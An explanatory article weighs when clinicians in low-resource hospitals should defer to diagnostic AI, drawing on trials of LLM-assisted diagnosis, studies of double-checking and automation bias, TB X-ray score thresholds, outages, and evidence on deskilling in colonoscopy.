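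A later check can catch fewer errors when the same wrong AI answer influences both doctors. In the illustration, the AI was wrong in 6.5 of the 20 errors per 100 that occur with AI, and in the other 13.5 it was right but the clinician did not follow it. Suppose the senior doctor also sees the AI's answer and catches none of the 6.5, but still catches 60% of the 13.5. Then 6.5 + 5.4 = 11.9 errors reach patients, compared with 12 without the AI. The hospital with a second check has lost almost all of the AI's benefit, and its break-even AI error rate has fallen from 30% to about 10%. The hospital without one still goes from 30 errors to 20, because it had no later check to weaken.

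This is an extreme case, since a senior doctor who examines the child would catch some of the AI's errors. But it means that the results of a trial in a well-staffed hospital may not apply to a hospital with one clinician. The AI could look useless in the well-staffed hospital and still help in the one-clinician hospital, where more errors would reach patients with or without the AI.

### Do two people check better than one?

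If two people each independently find 70% of problems, together they should find 91%. But people who know someone else is checking may check less themselves. Psychologists call this social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone.

In Skitka's flight simulation, a second crew member did not reduce errors. Out of six opportunities for each type of error, the 48 crews and 48 solo students averaged 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors, which meant missing events that the computer failed to announce. If each crew member had independently missed 31% of those events, both would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Some of the lost benefit may be because the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, or because crews communicated poorly, since only the pilot could press the buttons.

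In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants could check each of 144 automated decisions against the raw data while doing two other tasks. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who believed a crewmate was checking the same decisions checked only 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many decisions as the solo participants and done so independently.

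The automation in that experiment never failed. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) it did, and people who shared the monitoring each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair again did no better than one person. Pairs did do better when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. Loafing therefore isn't inevitable, though a hospital that tracks only a ward's overall results may encourage it.

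Working with a machine can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was right for three blocks of boards and then missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups had inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, so the students working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A clinician who opens every film marked "normal" could fail in the same way, and the hospital log would still list each film as checked.

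Two people did much better than one in a simpler task. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% that two independent people would have found, while people alone found 40%. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner, and they spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did. In the last block, where the marks stopped appearing, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people alone found 36%. The pairs also raised more false alarms in both experiments.

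Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference. In the mammogram task people had nothing else to do, while in the chemical plant they had two other jobs, and checking less left more time for those. The mammogram targets were also so hard to find that a second look was clearly worthwhile. When the first check is nearly always right, the second person has less reason to check carefully.

Hiding the first answer from the second checker probably helps too, although the two mammogram experiments showed no clear advantage. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested 198 people in pairs and found that those who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than those who checked together.

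These were simulations, mostly with students, and none involved a clinician checking an AI's diagnosis, but they give a rough idea of how much a second person might catch. In the mammogram task, pairs missed about half as many targets as people working alone, which is not far from the model's assumption that a second check catches 60% of errors. In the flight simulation, the second person caught almost nothing. A busy registrar who has already seen the AI's answer may not do much better. If so, a hospital with two clinicians on duty may have an error rate much closer to the unchecked hospital's 20 per 100 than to the 8 per 100 it expects.

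## Can deferring to the AI be the safer choice where no specialist is available?

Deferring to the AI can be safer for some tasks if the clinician on duty is less accurate than the AI and has trouble telling its good advice from its bad. A specialist might do better than either, but the AI should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide. The district hospital has only one clinical officer at night, and a remote health post may have no clinician at all. *Aletheia* (2026), which presents an offline diagnostic tool for Uganda, reports one physician per 25,000 patients there.

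### Doctors in Pakistan, health workers in Rwanda

Some of the strongest evidence for using an LLM in such places comes from Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial than the one with planted errors. Researchers trained 60 licensed physicians to use AI, then randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4o in addition to conventional resources. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Those with the LLM averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

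GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. This gap supports deferring to the LLM, while the 27.5-point gain supports only giving doctors access to one. The gap is still indirect evidence, because some physicians may have scored lower by asking the LLM poor questions rather than by rejecting good answers.

The physicians also beat the LLM in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the trial's lead researcher works. He says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Some of the 31% is probably chance, since scores vary from case to case, but the figure suggests that a doctor who always deferred would do worse in some cases.

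American doctors gained much less. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to half of 50 US physicians. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Americans had no special training in using it and may have had less to gain, although their scores aren't directly comparable with the Pakistani ones.

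Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, tested advice for community health workers, who have even less support. They collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 of these workers in four Rwandan districts. Experts rated answers to 524 of the questions from five LLMs and from local clinicians, using 11 five-point scales. All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians on every scale. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49, which was 0.83 points higher than the average for local general practitioners. The LLMs did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still scored higher than the clinicians, and their answers each cost less than a 500th as much.

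This is good evidence that an LLM can answer a health worker's question at least as well as the doctor who would otherwise take the call. But the experts rated written answers, so the study can't show what health workers would do with the advice or whether their patients would recover.

### Does a clinician's review improve the AI's answer?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that a human reviewer can make results worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute this partly to people's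 tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists other comparisons of clinicians and AI, including a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients, and an experiment by McDuff and colleagues on difficult published cases. The last column of the table below shows how much of the AI's advantage clinicians gained by using it.

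| Experiment | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Pakistani trial, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh's group, managing patients | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, right diagnosis among ten listed | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

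Clinicians using AI never outperformed the AI alone, although they came close when managing patients. In the first US trial, the AI-only answers benefited from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own prompts.

An officer who reviews the AI's advice has to be surprisingly good at it to make fewer errors than one who always defers. In the earlier invented example of 100 children with a cough, an officer who always defers makes the AI's 10 errors. If the officer's and the AI's errors are independent, only the AI is wrong about seven of the children and only the officer is wrong about 27. Reviewing the advice prevents an error each time the officer catches one of the AI's seven mistakes, but adds one each time they reject a correction for one of the 27. Even an officer who catches all seven must accept more than 20 of the 27 corrections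 to do better than always deferring. By comparison, the health workers in Kano followed just over a third of the helpful suggestions they received.

If the AI misdiagnoses only children whom the officer would also have misdiagnosed, having the officer review its diagnoses can't help. The officer would catch none of the AI's errors and would add a new one each time they rejected a correct diagnosis.

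### Four zones for dividing the work

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who disputed how to interpret the trial with planted errors, propose a framework based on the same two considerations. One is relative accuracy, meaning whether the clinician or the AI is right more often on a given task. The other is complementarity, which is high if they make their mistakes on different patients. Together these define four zones, each with its own workflow. In a district hospital, the workflows might look like this:

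| | Mistakes mostly on different patients | Mistakes mostly on the same patients |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Follow the AI unless the officer knows something it doesn't | Follow the AI and spend the officer's time elsewhere |
| **Clinician more accurate** | Officer decides first, then the AI checks | Officer decides without the AI |

Deferring to the AI is probably safer when a hospital with no radiologist has to read an adult's chest X-ray for tuberculosis. Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care gap* (2026) cites validation studies in low-resource settings in which software detected about 94.7% of tuberculosis cases. A clinician with little training in radiology is unlikely to match that, and may well miss the same faint shadows as the software. A positive film still needs a sputum test, because the detection rate doesn't measure false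 alarms.

Swissinfo gives the example of a pregnant woman with a headache. Meditron, a medical LLM, might prompt a health worker to ask about her blood pressure, because she could have pre-eclampsia, a treatable condition that can kill mother and child. An LLM may be more reliable than a tired health worker at listing the dangerous causes of a headache, but only the health worker can measure her blood pressure and notice that her face is swollen.

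Judging whether the feverish three-year-old is struggling to breathe belongs in the bottom right. The officer can watch her chest, but the LLM has only the officer's notes, so any mistake in them carries over to its answer.

These placements are educated guesses, and they depend on who is working. For example, the X-ray moves to the bottom row on the day a radiologist visits. Each task also has only one placement, although it may be safer to defer to some kinds of advice than to others. Following a recommendation to measure blood pressure takes a minute, even if the reading turns out to be unnecessary, whereas deferring to the LLM when it finds nothing wrong could mean sending a sick woman home. An officer could therefore agree to carry out every simple check the LLM recommends, but never skip one because the LLM didn't recommend it. The agreement shouldn't cover drugs, which can do harm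 themselves, or scarce laboratory tests.

### What the test scores leave out

The main objection to deference is that a written case already contains much of the information a clinician would have to gather. Goh's cases came from real patients and included the history, examination and laboratory results. At the district hospital, someone has to ask the right questions and notice the right signs before an LLM has anything to analyze.

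Supporters of AI can cite experiments in which it gathered the information itself. In one by Tu and colleagues, included in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, an AI questioned actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Its first diagnosis was right in 78% of them, compared with 66% for primary care physicians. But everyone communicated by text, which the physicians weren't used to, and nobody could examine the patients.

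A study of 76 real emergency cases suggests that the AI's advantage doesn't depend on a complete file. epocrates reports that OpenAI's o1 identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, and that the gap was widest when the least information was available. The model still relied on what staff had written down.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, which chooses its next question or test step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Medical Economics, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. This makes the comparison unfair to doctors in a city hospital but quite realistic for an officer alone at night, although the system's $8,000 budget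 for tests is much less realistic.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A hypothetical AI might make 100 errors per 1,000 patients, 10 of them fatal, while an officer makes 300, five of them fatal. The AI would cause twice as many deaths despite making a third as many errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 24 AI systems on cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. Following the worst system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which is another reason not to be reassured when an LLM finds nothing wrong.

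Unaided clinicians make grave errors too, so a hospital would need to know how often they and the AI each make them. In a randomized study in the same paper, 101 US generalist physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources. That supports using AI as an aid, but it doesn't show whether a clinical officer who always followed it would cause more or less severe harm.

Often nobody knows how accurate the AI is locally. *Aletheia* reports that the Ugandan tool's first suggestion was right in eight of ten test cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The officer's accuracy is usually unknown too, and supporters of deference could fairly ask why only the AI's accuracy has to be proven. But the lack of data on the officer is not evidence in favor of the AI, and a hospital that knows neither rate can't tell whether deferring is safer.

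Better scores may also fail to make patients healthier. Ranji makes this objection to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The trial is a fair warning about relying on test scores, but it isn't strong evidence against deference because the Kenyan clinicians ignored much of the AI's good advice. A trial of deference would need a group of clinicians who followed the AI by default.

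A 2023 trial with real patients, described by Medical Economics, comes closer to that for a much narrower task. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Insulin dosing is unusually well suited to deference because blood-sugar readings can quickly reveal a wrong dose, whereas a missed pneumonia may produce no such signal until the child is very ill.

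### What would a better model change?

The LLMs in these studies are older and weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and the US trials used GPT-4. A newer model should make fewer errors of its own and may also be less likely to repeat the clinician's.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first alone and then with notes from an imaginary clinician who hadn't thought of the right diagnosis. With the notes, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often. The drop for GPT-5 was 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, while Gemini-3-Pro hardly changed.

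The notes also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9% and Gemini-3-Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%. When an officer defers to a model like GPT-4o, its advice may simply repeat the officer's own mistake. Newer models do better, but their rates are still too high to assume that an LLM will flag a dangerous plan. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, however, all 21 versions did better, by an average of 20.4 points, partly because they could copy the answer.

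Rejecting good advice also does more harm when the model is better. If the AI in the invented example made two errors per 100 instead of 10, an officer who always deferred would make two as well. An officer who accepted half of the AI's right corrections and half of its wrong ones would make about 16.

But a model's errors on real patients can't fall to two in 100 if more than two in 100 notes leave out essential facts. A better LLM might give the officer no reassurance about the feverish girl until someone had counted her breaths, but the officer would still have to count them correctly and the hospital would still need antibiotics.

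### Is it wrong to withhold the AI?

In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) argues that withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. He says that in many places the alternative to AI-assisted care is no care. He doesn't want AI to replace health workers, and he thinks communities should help design the systems they will use.

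His argument is strongest where there really is no one else. It is weaker where an African government could hire some of the continent's many unemployed health workers but finds software cheaper. The JAMA essay quotes the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect it to become the best care available, but poor patients could be the first to get it, before anyone has shown that it is the best.

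Chris Zielinski, a reader who replied to Vota, objects that AI can't take moral or legal responsibility for a mistake, so a human should always manage the AI. He also asks what the staffing benefit is if a physician must always be present. Physicians in the Pakistani trial did much better with the LLM even though it replaced none of them. That partly answers his question, but it doesn't help a health post that has no physician.

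The head of the American Medical Association made a similar case for human control in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would probably prefer a doctor, but a patient at the district hospital may not have one available.

Requiring a clinician to approve every answer doesn't guarantee that the answers are properly checked either. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a paper by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. An officer working alone with a full waiting room may have the authority to challenge the AI but too little time to assess its output. If the officer approves answers without checking them, the hospital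 is already deferring to the AI, without having decided which tasks are safe enough for that.

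## What happens when the AI performs badly on local patients or stops working?

A hospital that relies on an AI needs it to be accurate on local patients and running when a clinician needs it. An outage is usually obvious, but poor accuracy is much harder to spot because the software still returns a score for every film.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of a sepsis-prediction model that performed poorly, though routine use in hospitals had not exposed the problem. In an outside test it scored 0.63, which means it gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

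### Why accuracy measured elsewhere may not hold

The X-ray machine, the way staff position the patient and the quality of the image can all change an AI image reader's score, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review. Old scars from tuberculosis (TB) or another chronic lung disease can look like active disease and cause false alarms, while TB may look unusual on an X-ray in older people and people with HIV. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond overall accuracy* that TB is often harder to see in people without symptoms. An image reader tested mostly on patients with obvious disease could therefore perform worse in a screening tent than its test results suggest.

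LLMs have the same problem with text. In the Rwandan experiment, answers were slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. The LLM in Nairobi misread a local abbreviation and flagged oxygen readings that are normal at that altitude. Testing the model only on notes from a coastal American hospital would not have revealed either of the Nairobi mistakes.

Disease rates matter even if the software has the same error rates everywhere. TB screening is a good example because it is the main use of AI image readers in places without radiologists.

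### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

X-rays can reveal TB in people who have no cough, but they are difficult to read without training. Computer-aided detection software gives each X-ray a score, and people whose X-rays score above a chosen threshold have their sputum tested for TB bacteria. WHO (2021) recommended that this software may replace human readers for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it.

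*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent evaluations, covers 52,835 people in Uganda whom a screening program X-rayed near health facilities, markets and transport hubs. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software flagged an estimated 79.1% of people with TB (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared an estimated 94.8% of people without it (its specificity). That sensitivity is well below the roughly 94.7% in the validation studies mentioned earlier, though those studies may have used different software, thresholds and patients.

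The positive predictive value is the chance that a person with a flagged film really has TB:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the Ugandan sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at three disease rates. The lowest is the national prevalence that Sung and colleagues cite for Uganda. The other two are illustrative, and the highest might be close to the rate in a hospital clinic for people with a long-lasting cough.

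| Prevalence of TB | People with TB | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Chance that a flagged person has TB | Chance that an unflagged person has TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 24 | 518 | 4% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 79 | 515 | 13% | 1 in 450 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 791 | 468 | 63% | 1 in 42 |

A clinician who started TB treatment based on the score alone would be wrong about 96% of the time in community screening and 37% of the time in the cough clinic. But an unflagged patient is much more likely to have TB in the cough clinic. An officer who learned to trust unflagged films during community screening and then moved to the cough clinic would miss TB in about one in 42 unflagged patients, even though the software had not got worse.

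Sensitivity and specificity would probably also change. Patients in the cough clinic may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, but also more scars and other infections that the software could mistake for TB. Scott (2025) notes that chest X-rays are less specific where HIV and previous TB are common.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold finds more TB but requires more sputum tests. When Sung and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9% and specificity fell to 83.6%. If 1% of 10,000 people have TB, that change would find about 11 more cases and require about 1,120 more tests. A program with plenty of test cartridges might be able to run roughly 100 tests for each extra case, but a hospital with one heavily used machine might not.

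Both sensitivities depend on an assumption. The program did not ask people who scored below 0.1 for sputum, so Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure is 0.3%, sensitivity at the recommended threshold falls from 79.1% to 65.6%. Staff in any program that tests only high scorers learn far more about false alarms than about missed cases.

The same score can also correspond to different risks in different patients. Among men aged 15 to 39, a score of 0.47 corresponded to a 2% chance of a positive sputum test. Among women aged 40 and over, the score for the same risk was 0.89. Using separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, but it required no extra tests.

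*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières program in a poor district of Manila chose its threshold. The program used a different product, which scores films from 0 to 100. Before the software arrived, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for sputum tests. The team ran the same 641 films through the software and ranked them by score. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of about 27 would refer the same share of people as the radiologists had. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases.

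Laboratory capacity soon affected the choice of threshold. The program could screen up to 87 people a day but test only about 30 of those the software flagged. Within two weeks the software was flagging 37.5% of people screened, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After nearly eight months the team raised it again, to 32, and referrals fell below 25%.

The share of all screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% at a threshold of 28 to 4.2% at 32. If it had stayed at 4.9%, the program would have found about 38 more cases among the 5,658 people screened at the higher threshold. A change in who was being screened may explain some or all of that difference. The program also tested anyone with symptoms, whatever their score, which would have caught some of the cases below the threshold.

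Matching the radiologists' referral rate is a practical way to start, but it doesn't show that the software picks the right people, because it could also refer 35% and choose different patients. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* sets out a stricter method for TB programs. Carnimeo and colleagues consider it the most rigorous approach but warn that it requires a full research study, which some programs can't afford. District hospitals without a research team are among the places that most need this calibration, but they are also among the least able to do it.

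WHO advises programs to calibrate thresholds locally, but one calibration may not last. Carnimeo and colleagues note that performance varies between products and between versions of the same product, so the same score can mean something different after a software update. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports accuracy as ranges because the reviewers could not combine results across programs or evaluations. A hospital therefore can't apply a general accuracy figure for TB software to the product it bought.

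The guidance also has an age limit. In June 2025, six products met WHO's standards for people aged 15 and older, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO did not yet recommend such software for younger children, and it said that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. The feverish three-year-old with a haze beside her heart is far below that age limit, and she has pneumonia, not TB. An image reader would still score her film unless someone had configured it not to.

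### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

A well-known early example of an AI running into trouble in local use comes from Thailand. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers studied 11 clinics where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and an AI checked the images for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The nurses had previously sent photographs to an eye specialist and waited weeks for an answer, whereas the AI could reply within minutes. It had been highly accurate in laboratory tests, but in the clinics it rejected some of the photographs.

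Emma Beede and her colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that, in the first six months, the AI rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received because their quality was too poor to grade. The nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and some of the rejected images looked readable to them. Under the system's rules, patients with ungradable images had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes.

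Rejecting a bad image is safer than calling it normal, but a laboratory accuracy figure calculated from gradable images doesn't cover the fifth of patients whose images were rejected. Slow internet caused further delays because staff had to upload the photographs to a remote server. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

The study is now old, and image-reading AI has improved. Its findings on lighting and internet connections may be less outdated than its software, because installing a better model doesn't darken the room or speed up the connection.

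### When the power or the connection fails

The World Bank and three partner organizations estimated in 2023 that close to a billion people in low- and lower-middle-income countries depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none. In sub-Saharan Africa, about half of facilities had unreliable power. These figures include small clinics, which generally have worse power supplies than hospitals. Good counts of internet connections in hospitals are harder to find. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024, but that is only a rough guide to whether hospitals have a reliable connection at all hours.

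Whether clinicians lose the AI's advice during an outage depends on where the software runs. A program on a laptop, like the Ugandan diagnostic tool, can keep working through an internet failure and a short power cut. Penda's AI Consult sends each record to a remote model, so clinicians lose its advice when the connection fails, even if the clinic has power. A long power cut can also shut down the X-ray machine, the laboratory analyzer and the electronic record of the patient's earlier visits. Clinicians then lose both the AI and the tests that might replace it, which is known as a common-cause failure.

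Partial failures may be more dangerous than complete ones. If an alert system stops responding and the screen shows no alert, a clinician may assume the system found no problem. Penda's green tick helps because an officer who sees that it is missing can tell that no check took place, but an officer seeing the fortieth patient of the day may not notice.

The best-measured hospital outages occurred in rich countries, and none of them involved the loss of a diagnostic AI. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across England's National Health Service. Saira Ghafur and colleagues found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day than normal that week, with no detectable change in mortality. In June 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 procedures.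 King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to one patient's death.

The London hospitals could postpone routine care, send urgent samples to other laboratories and move patients elsewhere. A district hospital has fewer of these options, so it is only weakly reassuring that England had no measured rise in deaths. But district hospital staff may be much more used to working without computers, and a clinical officer who loses power every week probably keeps a paper register within reach.

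In the earlier invented example, the unchecked hospital had 20 errors per 100 children with AI and 30 without it. An outage would return it to 30 if the officer were still as good alone as before the AI arrived. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns that clinicians who have grown used to AI may do worse than they originally did if it suddenly becomes unavailable. She was commenting on a study of colonoscopy in Poland, which is still the most discussed evidence of deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after long use of an automated aid.

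### Did Polish endoscopists lose skill?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. After its introduction, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

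The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

Before AI was introduced, the clinicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

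Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the AI made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was running, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this heavier workload, rather than the AI, may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, which could happen much faster and might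 be easier to reverse.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Detection fell on both AI and non-AI days, as it would if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. But the same pattern could arise if doctors had become less attentive in general and the AI made up for only half of the resulting loss in detection.

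Other details make the result look fragile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that secondary measures did not significantly decline, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five female endoscopists but by only 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. The women's detection rate had started at 37.5%, so some of their decline may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

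In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into finding them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding how to treat a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. During an outage, the distinction would matter little to the patient, because the doctor would have to find growths without help. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

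### Later studies from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure is convenient but less established than adenoma detection.

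| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors changed significantly between the first and last phases. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on but had no measurable benefit for the experienced ones. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the results give little evidence about them individually.

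The Norwegian study found no deskilling, but it can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95% confidence interval runs from odds 24% lower after the AI to odds 12% higher. By a rough calculation, that range is from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of attention might fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a hospital with unreliable power, because an outage interrupts regular use and the AI usually comes back the next day.

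A Japanese study, summarized in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), had a similar mix of procedures with and without AI but reached a different result. Over three years, 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies. In the procedures done without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a modest loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group says it found no evidence of deskilling but that the studies differ too much for firm conclusions.

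Deskilling therefore remains plausible but unproven, even for colonoscopy. It would also have to be large to outweigh the benefit of a useful AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the officer's unaided error rate rises from 30 to 36 per 100 after a year with the AI. In the earlier model, errors with the AI running would rise from 20 to 23, because the officer catches fewer of its mistakes and contributes fewer right answers. If the AI works nine days in ten, the average is about 24, still below the original 30. But patients who come when the AI is down face an error rate of 36, and they would have been safer if the hospital had never installed it.

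### Losing a skill and never learning it

Nobody appears to have measured deskilling in a low-resource hospital. The colonoscopy studies come from Poland, Norway and Japan. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched specifically for research from Latin America and found no eligible study from the region on any of the AI risks it reviewed. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials measured care with the AI, or compared it with care from clinicians who didn't have it, but they did not take the AI away and test the people who had used it.

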